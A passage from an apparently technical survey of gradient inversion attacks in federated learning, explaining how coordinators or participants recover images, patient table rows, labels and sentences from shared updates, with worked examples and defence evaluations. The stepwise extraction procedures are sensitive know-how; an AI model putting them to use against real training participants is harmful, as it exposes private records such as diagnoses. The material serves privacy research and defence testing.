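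Many systems also compress updates to save bandwidth, which can make an attack less effective. When participants rounded each gradient entry to two bits, the attacks on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-100 failed, and the model lost no more than 5% accuracy. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, had almost no effect on the attacks. Du and colleagues conclude that simple processing is an adequate defence, but they accept accuracy losses of up to 30%. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, show that adding noise of constant strength can keep the model's final error above the best achievable level, however long training continues.

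### How normalisation statistics help an attacker

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them during training, using the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers also keep running averages of both statistics for use after training. In "inference mode", they use the stored averages instead.

If a participant returns the running averages, the attacker can add another condition to the search: the guess must produce the same means and variances in every normalisation layer. Earlier attacks used the returned averages directly, although these mostly reflect older batches. Valadi and colleagues realised that the coordinator can recover the exact figures. The layer updates its running mean by the rule

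$$\mu_t=(1-\rho)\,\mu_{t-1}+\rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

The coordinator sent out $\mu_{t-1}$ and received $\mu_t$, so it can solve for the batch's own mean:

$$\mu_{\text{batch}}=\frac{\mu_t-(1-\rho)\,\mu_{t-1}}{\rho}$$

The usual value of $\rho$ is 0.1. If the coordinator sent a mean of 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch's mean was $10\times2.3-9\times2.0=5.0$. An earlier attack would have searched for an image with a mean of 2.3. A similar calculation gives the variance. Both values are exact only if the participant took a single step.

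Valadi and colleagues tried this on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Using the exact statistics raised the structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, from 0.030 to 0.054. Both scores are very low, but the researchers judged success partly by looking at the recovered images, which kept some recognisable content. Withholding the statistics removed only part of the advantage, since statistics estimated from other images gave a score of 0.040. However, the researchers chose the estimate that worked best, which a real attacker could not do without seeing the originals.

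Participants often do not need to send batch normalisation statistics. Du and colleagues point out that a designer can easily replace batch normalisation with another kind of layer.

### A cheaper test than a full attack

An attack can fail because the gradient contains too little information about the image, or because the search went wrong. Valadi and colleagues designed a "feasibility probe" to help distinguish these cases. The probe requires the true image, so it is useful to a developer testing a design but not to an attacker.

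The probe follows a straight line from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$:

$$x(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,x_0+\alpha\,x^*$$

At regular points on the line, the probe compares the next step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. If any random step reduces the gradient distance more, an attacker at that point would have no reason to move towards the image. The result, $\nu$, is the share of cases in which this happens. A value near 0 means that reducing the gradient distance consistently leads towards the true image, and a value near 1 means that the gradient distance gives the search almost no guidance.

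The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes through the network. A single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than one of those passes, and finding good settings for the attack raises the total to around 100,000 iterations.

Valadi and colleagues applied the probe and the full attack to three object detectors, networks that locate and name the things in a picture. Each update came from one image, and the attacker knew the labels.

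| Detector | $\nu$, training mode | $\nu$, inference mode | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Failed in both modes |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Failed (its two modes are the same) |

YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable only when the participant trained it in inference mode. Normalisation uses fixed numbers in that mode, whereas in training mode it depends on the image the attacker is trying to recover, which complicates the link between image and gradient. Developers do not normally train this detector in inference mode. They commonly train RetinaNet and DETR with fixed normalisation, but both models still resisted the attack.

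The successful attack also needed double-precision arithmetic, because the gradient distance changed by only about $10^{-10}$ between pure noise and the true image. With ordinary single precision, the attack produced a uniform image, and a tester could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

The same researchers attacked five image classifiers in their standard form, with one 224×224 image per update. Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and that was limited to coarse shapes and colours. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T gave faint traces of colour, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave almost pure noise. Adding a second image to the batch defeated the attack on Swin-T.

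Small design changes could reverse these results. After the researchers adapted the networks to 32×32 images by making the first layers shrink the picture less, attacks on both Swin models produced accurate reconstructions. A standard ResNet-18 resisted reconstruction in training mode, but a version that normalises before each convolution, rather than after, did not.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern image models in their usual configurations. Their conclusion doesn't cover a malicious coordinator or an attacker with a learned prior (a model already trained on similar images). It also excludes non-image data, including the patient tables in the Swedish hospital pilot that helped prompt the study. They also warn that medical-imaging projects often use small networks and low resolutions, which resemble the vulnerable cases.

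The experiments used only one target image per setting. The probe also does not distinguish vulnerable networks from resistant ones at 224×224 pixels, where it gives $\nu=0$ even for networks that resisted the attack.

### Evidence that realistic training still leaks

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. The gradient usually contains far more numbers than the attacker has to find. ResNet10, a small network, has 4.9 million parameters, about 48 times the number of pixel values in a batch of 128 handwritten digits. They also found that an older attack got stuck at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, whereas true images with a little noise added had distances below 0.1. The attack had therefore failed to find a matching gradient, rather than finding a wrong image whose gradient matched.

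The FedLeak attack changes the search in two ways. It matches only the larger half of the gradient entries, which its designers expect to carry most of the information about the image. It also computes the pixel adjustment at two nearby points and blends the results, so the search slows down when the two disagree. Du and colleagues' results on GoogLeNet support partial matching, since using the gradient of one block with 2.27% of the parameters gave a better reconstruction than using the whole gradient.

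Fan and colleagues reviewed published federated projects and software to choose realistic settings. They found that batches typically held 16 to 64 records, and that participants usually took either one training step or one full pass through their data. Their main experiment had 100 participants, each with 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, and training usually started from a pre-trained ResNet10. The coordinator attacked at six points between the start of training and round 10,000, without access to normalisation statistics or similar images.

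With batches of 16, FedLeak achieved 18.4 dB after one local step, 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after 12, about one full pass through the data. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and found that 20.4% overlapped strongly in content. The figure was 0.35% for ROGS, an earlier attack that also requires knowledge of the participants' data. FedLeak took about 20 minutes per attack on one graphics card.

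A fifth is a substantial share, but unlike an attacker, the volunteers could see the originals. FedLeak also needs an individual participant's update. It became much weaker when the coordinator received only the sum of two participants' updates, and it failed with three.

Much longer local training is not a dependable defence either. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacked participants that took 100 or 250 steps. Most attacks compute the gradient for their guessed images at the starting model, but the participant's model has moved far from it by the end of training. NL-SME also searches for a better point near the line between the starting and returned models, and averages the gradients at two points around it.

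On CIFAR-100 images, NL-SME reached 26.1 dB after 100 steps and 23.9 dB after 250. FedLeak reached only 14.4 and 11.7 dB, and an attack using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) reached 21.2 and 18.4 dB. NL-SME did best at 25 steps, although the tests went as low as five.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The networks were small and mostly untrained, the normalisation was in inference mode, and the attacker knew the correct labels. Each participant also had only 50 images, so 250 steps meant 50 passes over the same images. Reconstruction got worse as participants held more images, so the number of local steps is a poor measure of protection without the number of different records involved.

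Attacks that use image generators are harder to interpret. A generator confines the search to plausible pictures, which helps at high resolutions. Du and colleagues found that these attacks worked better on large images than direct matching did, but did badly on images unlike the generator's training data, such as a cartoon guitar.

To test whether GGL, one of these attacks, was really using the gradient, Guo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise. GGL still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, because it had the labels. So a sharp reconstruction of a dog may reveal only that the participant had a photograph of some dog.

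Other learned priors do seem to extract real detail. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier attack, GradViT, recovered 224×224 images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. GradViT guided its search with statistics from a separate pre-trained network.

### Where the results conflict

The main studies tested quite different situations:

| Study | Images per step | Local steps | Networks | What the attacker had | Result |
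|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | Common image classifiers, early and late in training | Varied, including generators and normalisation statistics | Success mainly with small images, few steps and early rounds |
| Valadi and colleagues | 1, or 16 in one test | 1 | Modern classifiers and detectors | Labels, and exact or estimated normalisation statistics | Mostly failed |
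| Fan and colleagues | 16 to 64 | 1 to 12 | Mostly pre-trained ResNet10 | Training settings and inferred labels | A fifth recognisable at 12 steps |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly 10 | 5 to 250 | Small and mostly untrained | Training settings and correct labels | Good copies of small images |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a successful attack. FedLeak's reconstructions had an average LPIPS of 0.34, far above the 0.1 at which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable, yet the volunteers matched a fifth of them to the originals. Guo and colleagues describe 15.2 dB as unsatisfactory for the attacker, while Fan and colleagues treat 13.6 dB as evidence of a significant vulnerability. The images differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and a cut-off chosen for one dataset can't determine whether an attack succeeded on another.

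Other results do conflict. Du and colleagues found that matching breaks down for large images in large batches, but FedLeak recovered images at 19 dB from batches of 64 ImageNet photographs after a single step. The most likely explanation is that FedLeak uses a better search.

It may also explain a disagreement about network size. Guo and colleagues found that more complicated networks resisted attack better and recommended them as a defence. FedLeak did better on larger networks, gaining 1.2 dB going from 10 to 34 layers. A larger network returns more numbers, but only an effective search can exploit them. Size is therefore not a reliable protection against attacks that search well.

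The evidence on compression conflicts less than it seems to. Fan and colleagues report that, after one local step, rounding gradients stopped FedLeak only when it also reduced the model's accuracy to 10%. But they tested four bits and one bit, not the two-bit setting that had worked well for Du and colleagues.

The results for ResNet-18 are harder to explain. Valadi and colleagues could not reconstruct 16 small images from the standard version in training mode, while Fan and colleagues achieved 18.2 dB on batches of 32 tissue images. Normalisation mode might explain the difference, since switching to inference mode made the network vulnerable in Valadi and colleagues' study, but Fan and colleagues do not include it among the eight factors they list as influencing an attack. The attacks also differed, so FedLeak might succeed on networks that Valadi and colleagues found resistant.

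Researchers disagree about why attacks fail in these cases. Valadi and colleagues think that many different images often fit a modern network's gradient about equally well. On small-image versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the true direction nearly always beat the random ones in the probe, yet the attack produced a good image only if it started close to the true image. Fan and colleagues would probably blame the search. The experiment fits both explanations, and Valadi and colleagues accept that it does not establish theirs.

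### What a failed attack is worth

A failed attack shows only that one method, with certain settings, did not recover certain images from one configuration. It is stronger evidence if the tester used several current attacks, tuned each one, chose images likely to be vulnerable and checked the numerical precision. The evidence also weakens over time, because a coordinator that has stored the updates can try again when someone publishes a better method.

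The result may not hold if the configuration changes. In the experiments above, the outcome depended on whether a batch held one image or two, on the normalisation mode and on the design of the first layers. A tester should record all of these and repeat the test when any of them changes. The actual batch can also be smaller than the configured size, because a participant with only one record produces a batch of one.

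A failed reconstruction does not show that the update is harmless. The attacker may still have the labels, and the label of a medical scan may be the patient's diagnosis. Valadi and colleagues do not establish what an attacker could learn about attributes of the data, or by combining information from several rounds. Membership inference and property inference need separate tests.

The tester should also check an apparently successful attack, for example by running it again with random noise in place of the gradient, as Guo and colleagues did. Anything that appears in both runs came from the label or the generator, not from the gradient. The tester should also look at individual images, because an average score that may look reassuring, such as FedLeak's 13.6 dB, can include recognisable images. If a fifth of a hospital's 200 images were recognisable, that would be about 40 images.

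## Exact recovery of table rows and images from a network's first layer

Gradient matching searches for a record and usually finds only an approximation. With some networks, the coordinator can instead calculate the records from the gradient by division and subtraction. This works best when the first layer is "fully connected", which means each of its neurons receives every value in the record. Models for tables of patients or customers often start with such a layer, but modern image models rarely do.

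*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovered complete batches of 64 table rows with their labels in this way. The coordinator was honest-but-curious and needed only one gradient.

### Why division returns the record

A neuron $j$ in the first layer multiplies each value in the record $x$ by a weight and adds up the results and a bias. The ReLU function then passes the total on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise:

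$$z_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j,\qquad a_j=\max(0,z_j)$$

If the total is negative, a small change in the neuron's weights doesn't affect the loss, so the record contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If the total is positive, the record "activates" the neuron. The sensitivity $c_j$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ then grows with $z_j$. A small increase in the bias raises $z_j$ by the same amount, and a small increase in a weight raises it by that amount times the matching value in the record. Therefore

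$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=c_j\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}=c_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial w_j}{\partial L/\partial b_j}=x$$

The sensitivity cancels, so the coordinator doesn't need to know it.

Suppose a hospital's table lists age, smoking (1 for yes, 0 for no) and blood pressure. Patient A is (72, 1, 140) and is the only patient in the batch who activates a certain neuron, with a sensitivity of 0.02. The neuron's weight gradient is (1.44, 0.02, 2.80) and its bias gradient is 0.02. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns Patient A's row, (72, 1, 140).

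Removing the biases is an easy precaution for the output layer of a keyboard model, but it would help little here. The weight gradient's values are still proportional to the values in the row, and a coordinator that knows the smoking column contains only 0 and 1 can infer that the divisor was 0.02. Many training programs rescale the columns first, so division returns the rescaled values, which a coordinator can convert back if it knows the scaling.

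### Separating patients who share a neuron

When several records activate a neuron, its gradient is the sum of their contributions. Let patient B be (65, 0, 120), and suppose A and B both activate a second neuron, with sensitivities of 0.01 and 0.03:

$$0.01\,(72,1,140)+0.03\,(65,0,120)=(2.67,\;0.01,\;5.00)$$

The bias gradient is $0.01+0.03=0.04$, and dividing the weight gradient by it gives (66.75, 0.25, 125), which matches neither A nor B. But the coordinator already has A from the first neuron. Subtracting A's share leaves a weight gradient of (1.95, 0, 3.60) and a bias gradient of 0.03, and dividing the first by the second gives B.

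To calculate A's share, the coordinator runs A through its own copy of the model, and for that it needs A's label. It tries every possible label and checks which one explains the bias gradient at the neuron where A was alone. In a network with one hidden layer and the usual classification loss, the sensitivity of record $i$ at neuron $j$ is

$$c_{ij}=\frac1m\Big(\sum_k p_{ik}\,v_{kj}-v_{y_i j}\Big)$$

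where $m$ is the number of records in the batch, $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, $v_{kj}$ is the weight from the neuron to that class's score, and $y_i$ is the true class.

Say the classes are "ill" and "healthy", and the model gives A an 80% chance of being ill. The first neuron's weight to "healthy" is 0.2 higher than its weight to "ill". If A is ill, the formula predicts $0.2\times0.2/2=0.02$. If A is healthy, it predicts $-0.8\times0.2/2=-0.08$. The observed value was 0.02, so A is ill, and the coordinator has learned the diagnosis as well as the row.

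The same check exposes false records. Suppose the second neuron's weight to "healthy" is 0.1 higher than its weight to "ill". The mixed patient could account for the observed 0.04 only if the model gave that patient an 80% chance of being healthy. The model gives 20% for A and 60% for B, and the mixed patient lies between them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi call a successful match a certificate. They prove that two labels will almost never fit equally well if the weights are random, and they argue, but do not prove, that mixtures always fail. In their tests on eight datasets, every recovered record had the correct label.

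Certification is especially useful for tables. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing* that a badly reconstructed table row may look ordinary, whereas people can recognise a badly reconstructed photograph. Without the smoking column, for example, a patient of nearly 67 with a blood pressure of 125 would look plausible.

### Repeating the subtraction across a batch

For a whole batch, the coordinator repeats four steps:

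1. Divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron, and merge identical results.
2. Keep the results that pass the check, and note their labels.
3. Compute the gradient that these records alone would have produced, and subtract it from what remains.
4. Start again, and stop when no new record passes.

Each subtraction can leave more neurons with just one unknown record. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi took the idea from Luby transform codes, which restore lost data by repeatedly finding a sum with only one unknown term.

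In one run with 256 records and 1,024 neurons, the passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records before the process stalled. The total was 61 records, or 24% of the batch, whereas division alone would have recovered 17.

The first images recovered were unusual ones, often much darker than the rest, because they activated neurons that hardly any other images activated. In hospital data, the equivalent would be patients with rare combinations of values, who may also be the easiest to identify.

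The run also suggests a test for developers that takes little compute. The researchers drew up a grid showing which records activated which neurons, looked for neurons activated by only one record, deleted those records from the grid and repeated the search. This predicted the same 61 recoveries without any reconstruction. A participant could run the test on its own data before sending anything.

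### Why isolation alone misses ordinary records

Earlier attacks of this kind stopped after the first division, which severely limited them. For example, if three patients are aged 30, 45 and 60 and the neurons respond only to age, each neuron activates either above or below some threshold. One neuron might isolate the youngest patient and another the oldest, but none can isolate the 45-year-old.

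With more columns, the threshold becomes a flat boundary through the space of possible records. A neuron can isolate a record only if that record is a corner of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every record. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, used this to limit the expected number of records that isolation can recover from $n$ random records with $d$ columns:

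| How the records are spread | Recoverable records grow no faster than |
|---|---|
| Evenly within a ball | $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ |
| Evenly within a cube | $(\log n)^{d-1}$ |
| Normally distributed | $(\log n)^{(d-1)/2}$ |

For three columns, the first limit is $\sqrt n$. A batch 100 times as large has about 10 times as many recoverable records, so the recoverable share falls to a tenth of what it was. The limit is tighter for narrow tables, which made tables look relatively safe from these attacks.

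Subtraction lets the coordinator recover more records than the limit because the limit is based only on the corners of the original batch. Once the coordinator has removed the 60-year-old's record, the 45-year-old's is the only one left that triggers a neuron that activates above 40. The coordinator can't recover a record in the middle until it has removed enough of the records around it, so the process can stall.

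Real tables may also differ from the random records the theorem assumes. If every column holds yes-or-no answers, each distinct row is a corner of a cube, so in principle a neuron could isolate any one of them.

### How much the experiments recovered

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, random starting weights and a single FedSGD step. An honest-but-curious coordinator recovered these shares of the records:

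| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (table of phone-sensor data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The researchers' summary of their image results, 94 to 100% recovery for batches of up to 128, holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

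The coordinator recovered about 121 photographs from a batch of 128 ImageNet images but only about 45 from a batch of 256, so the larger batch reduced the number recovered as well as the share. The process stalled sooner because more records shared the same 1,000 neurons. A coordinator that alters the model can recover many more records.

The HARUS experiment doesn't establish how well the passive attack would work on a clinical table with 15 columns. HARUS has 561 columns, computed from the movements of 30 people who wore a smartphone at the waist. The smaller table would have far fewer corners at which the process could start.

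All the experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the arithmetic used in most training. With less precise gradients, larger rounding errors would carry over from each subtraction to the next.

### SPEAR and SPEAR++

Subtraction is not the only exact method. In 2024, Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, became the first to recover whole batches exactly, beyond a single record, for an honest-but-curious coordinator. Their attack starts from the layer's entire weight gradient $G$, which is a product of two matrices:

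$$G=C\,X^{\top}$$

Here $C$ contains the sensitivity of every record at every neuron, and $X$ contains the records. If the batch is smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of columns, the rank of $G$ (the number of linearly independent rows) normally equals the number of records. A participant that withholds its example count may still reveal the batch size this way.

Standard algebra can split $G$ into two matrices $L$ and $R$ of the right sizes, but these are scrambled versions of $C$ and $X^\top$. An unknown square matrix $Q$ unscrambles them:

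$$C=LQ,\qquad X^{\top}=Q^{-1}R$$

ReLU helps the coordinator find $Q$. In an untrained network, each record fails to activate about half the neurons, so about half of $C$ is zero. A wrong $Q$ produces far fewer zeros. SPEAR picks small groups of neurons at random and, for each group, solves for the column of $Q$ that would be correct if one record activated none of them. It keeps the column if it produces enough zeros in $C$.

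The chance of a lucky pick roughly halves with each extra record, which limited the attack to batches of about 25. With 200 neurons, SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 CIFAR-10 images but only 63% of batches of 24, despite trying up to two billion groups. For batches of 16 rows from the ADULT census data, it restored every category correctly, and its average error in the numerical columns was 20.4, compared with 4,922.7 for an earlier attack designed for tables.

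*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random picks with a gradual search for directions that produce many zeros. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the new attack recovered all CIFAR-10 batches of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered all batches of 150. A wider layer helps the attack because it gives the coordinator more equations.

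At around 1,000 neurons, subtraction seems to work on larger batches than SPEAR++. It recovered two-thirds of the images in CIFAR-10 batches of 128, while SPEAR++ often failed at a smaller batch size and always failed at a larger one. The results are only roughly comparable, because SPEAR++ attacked a deeper network and its score counts only batches recovered almost perfectly, while the subtraction score counts individual images.

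The two methods also suit different tables. The SPEAR attacks require more columns than records in the batch, a condition that Diana and colleagues note tables rarely meet. Subtraction does not require this in principle, although the batches of HARUS rows that it recovered completely did meet the condition.

### Which applications have a suitable first layer

Diana and colleagues observe that fully connected networks are a common choice for tables. Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a patient record have no natural arrangement that a more specialised layer could use. A hospital predicting readmission or a bank predicting default may well feed each row directly into a fully connected ReLU layer.

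A two-class logistic regression, by contrast, has in effect one neuron, which every record activates. Division therefore returns a mixture of the batch's records, or the exact record if the batch contains only one.

Most modern image models begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Its gradient sums the contributions from all positions, so division returns a weighted average of small patches even if the batch holds a single image. The first layer also gives too few equations to determine the image. In VGG-16, an older image network, it has 64 filters of 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights in total, while a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values.

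The ImageNet figures above are therefore weak evidence about ordinary photo applications. The researchers fed the photographs directly into a fully connected layer, which image model developers would seldom do, and left convolutional first layers to future work.

Convolutional networks can still leak images, because many have fully connected layers further on. The algebra recovers the inputs to such a layer, which are features that the earlier layers extracted from the image. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered these features almost perfectly from VGG-16 for batches of 16, then searched for images that produce them. These images had an LPIPS of 0.362, which is better than the 0.562 from gradient matching alone but still far from exact.

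In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) went further by tracing features back to the image. They obtain the features by division, then treat each weight gradient in the preceding convolutional layer as an equation for that layer's input, and repeat this for each earlier layer. They developed the method for single images and then extended it to small batches. Diana and colleagues warn that pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, can disrupt this tracing. They also cite exact recovery from attention-based image networks, so a network without a fully connected first layer is not necessarily safe.

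Replacing ReLU may not help either. Leaky ReLU passes on a small part of a negative total, so it removes the zeros that the exact attacks depend on. But *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the fact that every division still returns a mixture of the batch whose shares add up to 1. These mixtures define a much smaller space that contains the true records, and the attacker can steer gradient matching towards it. On a trained, fully connected network with Leaky ReLU, this reduced the LPIPS for batches of 64 small photographs from 0.329 to 0.067. The copies are approximate, but most people would recognise them.

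### Local steps, sums and noise

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi assumed a single FedSGD step and a coordinator that sees one participant's gradient. Changing either assumption weakens the attack, sometimes only slightly.

If only patient A activates a neuron throughout several steps of plain gradient descent, each step changes the neuron's weights by A's record times some number, and its bias by that same number. The total changes keep this proportion, so dividing the total weight change by the total bias change still returns A's record. Subtraction is harder, because the coordinator would need the sensitivities from intermediate models that it never received. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work.

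SPEAR++ still succeeded on 92% of updates after participants trained locally for 75 steps, making 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, with 4,000 neurons. The researchers lowered their threshold for success from 90 dB to 25 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6%. They used a learning rate of 0.01, and a higher rate would move the model further from the version the coordinator knows.

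A sum of several participants' gradients has the same form as the gradient of one large batch. FedLeak, the gradient-matching attack, failed once the coordinator saw only the sum of three updates. For subtraction, three participants with 20 records each are roughly equivalent to one with 60, and the attack works well on a batch of that size. Larger sums protect much better, but the passive attack still recovered 2% of a batch of 1,024 HARUS rows, or about 20 complete rows. If those rows had come from a sum, the coordinator would not know which participant held them unless their contents revealed it.

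Dimitrov and colleagues suggested that sums over many participants could make recovery computationally intractable. The following year, SPEAR++ removed much of the computational obstacle to their attack.

Noise directly changes the result of the division. In the first example, an error of 0.0001 in the bias gradient would turn patient A into (71.6, 1.0, 139.3), which still reveals A. An error of 0.01 could produce (48, 0.67, 93). Noise also makes the check that separates real records from mixtures less reliable, so the coordinator may subtract a false record and corrupt every later calculation.

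Weak noise did not stop SPEAR++. With noise of 0.0001 on each gradient entry, about the size of a typical entry, it recovered 75% of batches of 20 images at the lower 25 dB standard. The researchers had limited the gradient's length to 2, so the noise was a tiny fraction of the limit, whereas Gboard's noise was seven times its limit. The test therefore provides little evidence about how SPEAR++ would perform against noise strong enough to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

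## Sentences recovered by another participant in language-model training

Suppose four hospitals jointly fine-tune (continue training) an existing language model, each using its own discharge letters. Each hospital receives the new shared model after every round. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant in this position can recover whole sentences from the other participants' text by comparing two successive models.

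This attack starts from the average of the participants' updates, which every participant can work out, whereas most attacks in the previous sections start from one participant's update, which only the coordinator receives. The researchers simulated the participants and used public collections of text, so no operator had to respond to a leak.

### Which tokens a gradient reveals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A table holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the text. The length of a row is the model's hidden dimension, $d$, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2.

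The model never looks up the row of an absent token, so that row's gradient is zero. The non-zero rows therefore reveal which tokens the participants used. For example, if the row for "metformin" has a non-zero gradient, somebody's letters mentioned the drug. McMahan and colleagues warned about this leak for a simpler model.

This works cleanly only if the model has separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. GPT-2, Gemma and some small Llama models use one table for both, so the prediction step gives almost every row a non-zero gradient. In Pythia-160M, a small model with separate tables, Shrikanth and colleagues identified 866 of the 921 tokens in use, with no false positives. The tokens they missed were probably the last in their sentences, which the model predicts but never reads. In GPT-2 they found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four-fifths of the tokens they listed were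 not in use.

### DAGER's test and where it fails

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify tokens without the embedding table's gradient. An honest-but-curious coordinator can run the attack using the weight gradient of an attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text. As in the SPEAR attack on table rows, this gradient is a product of two matrices, one of which holds the layer's inputs.

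Every column of this gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the batch's token embeddings. If the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens, these sums fill only part of the $d$-dimensional space. This part is the gradient's span. The embeddings of the batch's tokens normally lie in the span, and those of other tokens almost never do.

For example, if the hidden dimension is 3 and a text has two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), then in any weighted sum of the two embeddings, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. A candidate token with the embedding (1, 1, 1) doesn't fit this pattern, so the attacker rejects it. If the text had also contained that token, weighted sums of the three embeddings could produce any three numbers, and every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

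DAGER applies the test in two stages. It first checks every token in the vocabulary against the first attention layer. It then uses the second layer to build sentences. In models such as GPT-2, that layer's input at each position also depends on the earlier tokens, so the attacker extends a partial sentence one token at a time and keeps the extensions that pass.

The attack fails abruptly at the hidden dimension. Petrov and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which counts matching tokens regardless of order. On film reviews, the score for GPT-2 fell from 98% with 32 reviews in the batch to 3% with 64 and zero with 128. For LLaMa-2, which has a larger hidden dimension, the score was still 99.7% with 128 reviews, so a larger model can leak more text from one gradient.

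An average over several participants seemed much safer, because four hospitals that each contribute 32 sentences of 16 tokens produce 2,048 tokens, well above GPT-2's limit of 768. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) weakened this assumption. In its attack, the coordinator proposes many candidate sentences and selects the few whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. The attack recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 sentences, though often inexactly.

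### From two models to the other participants' sentences

In the setting that Shrikanth and colleagues studied, $c$ participants each return one gradient, as in FedSGD, and the coordinator updates the model with their plain average, $G$. A participant has the models from before and after the update, so it can compute $G=(w_t-w_{t+1})/\eta$, just as a coordinator can recover one participant's gradient from its returned parameters. Removing its own gradient leaves the residual, the average gradient of everyone else:

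$$R=\frac{c\,G-G^{(\text{own})}}{c-1}$$

Suppose one parameter falls from 0.500 to 0.488 with a learning rate of 0.01. The average gradient is 1.2, so the gradients of the four hospitals add up to 4.8. If the attacker's own gradient was 0.6, the other three gradients add up to 4.2 and average 1.4. The attacker repeats this calculation for every parameter.

The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. List the tokens with non-zero embedding gradients.
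2. Build candidate sentences from them, keeping only the most promising partial sentences at each step.
3. Check which candidates were really in the training text.
4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the residual and start again, until no new sentence passes.

The second step uses the output table, from which the model predicts the next token. If a letter contains "the patient was discharged", training pulls the output row for "discharged" towards the network's internal summary of "the patient was". The gradient of that row therefore contains the summaries of all the phrases that "discharged" followed. The attacker computes the same kind of summary for its own partial sentence and checks whether it points in a similar direction to the row's gradient. The attacker also somewhat favours fluent text. In one test, the full method recovered 100 sentences. It recovered none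 without comparing summaries, and 48 without favouring fluent text.

For the check, the attacker computes the gradient that a candidate sentence alone would give to each of its tokens' embedding rows. Let $g$ be this gradient for one token and $r$ the matching row of the residual. The scale that fits best is

$$\beta=\frac{g\cdot r}{|g|^2}$$

If $g$ is (2, 4) and $r$ is (0.02, 0.04), then $\beta$ is 0.01 and the fit is exact. The same $\beta$ must also fit a second set of gradients, taken from the output of the network's first block. The attacker accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens pass, their values of $\beta$ are nearly equal, and one of them is near the end of the sentence.

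If a token occurs in several sentences, its row mixes their contributions and will usually fail the check. The method therefore seems to depend on tokens found in only one sentence, such as a surname or part of a phone number, which are often the most sensitive. Subtraction helps with shared tokens, as it did with batches of images, by removing the other sentences' contributions from the row.

The method can work when the number of tokens exceeds the hidden dimension because it does not use DAGER's test. It obtains the second set of gradients from the first feed-forward layer, which is usually about four times as wide as the hidden dimension. That layer's width limits only the number of distinct tokens, so repeats of a token count once. The Pythia-160M batch had 921 distinct tokens, more than the model's hidden dimension of 768 but far fewer than the layer's width of 3,072.

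### How much the experiments recovered

Shrikanth and colleagues attacked Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and the larger GPT-J-6B. The text came from film reviews, emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and medical papers. These are some of the results for Pythia-160M:

| Text | Sentences × maximum tokens | Tokens relative to hidden dimension | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 × 16 | 2.7 times | 100 (78%) |
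| Emails | 128 × 16 | 2.7 times | 123 (96%) |
| Medical papers | 128 × 16 | 2.7 times | 117 (91%) |
| Film reviews | 512 × 8 | 5.3 times | 41–43% |
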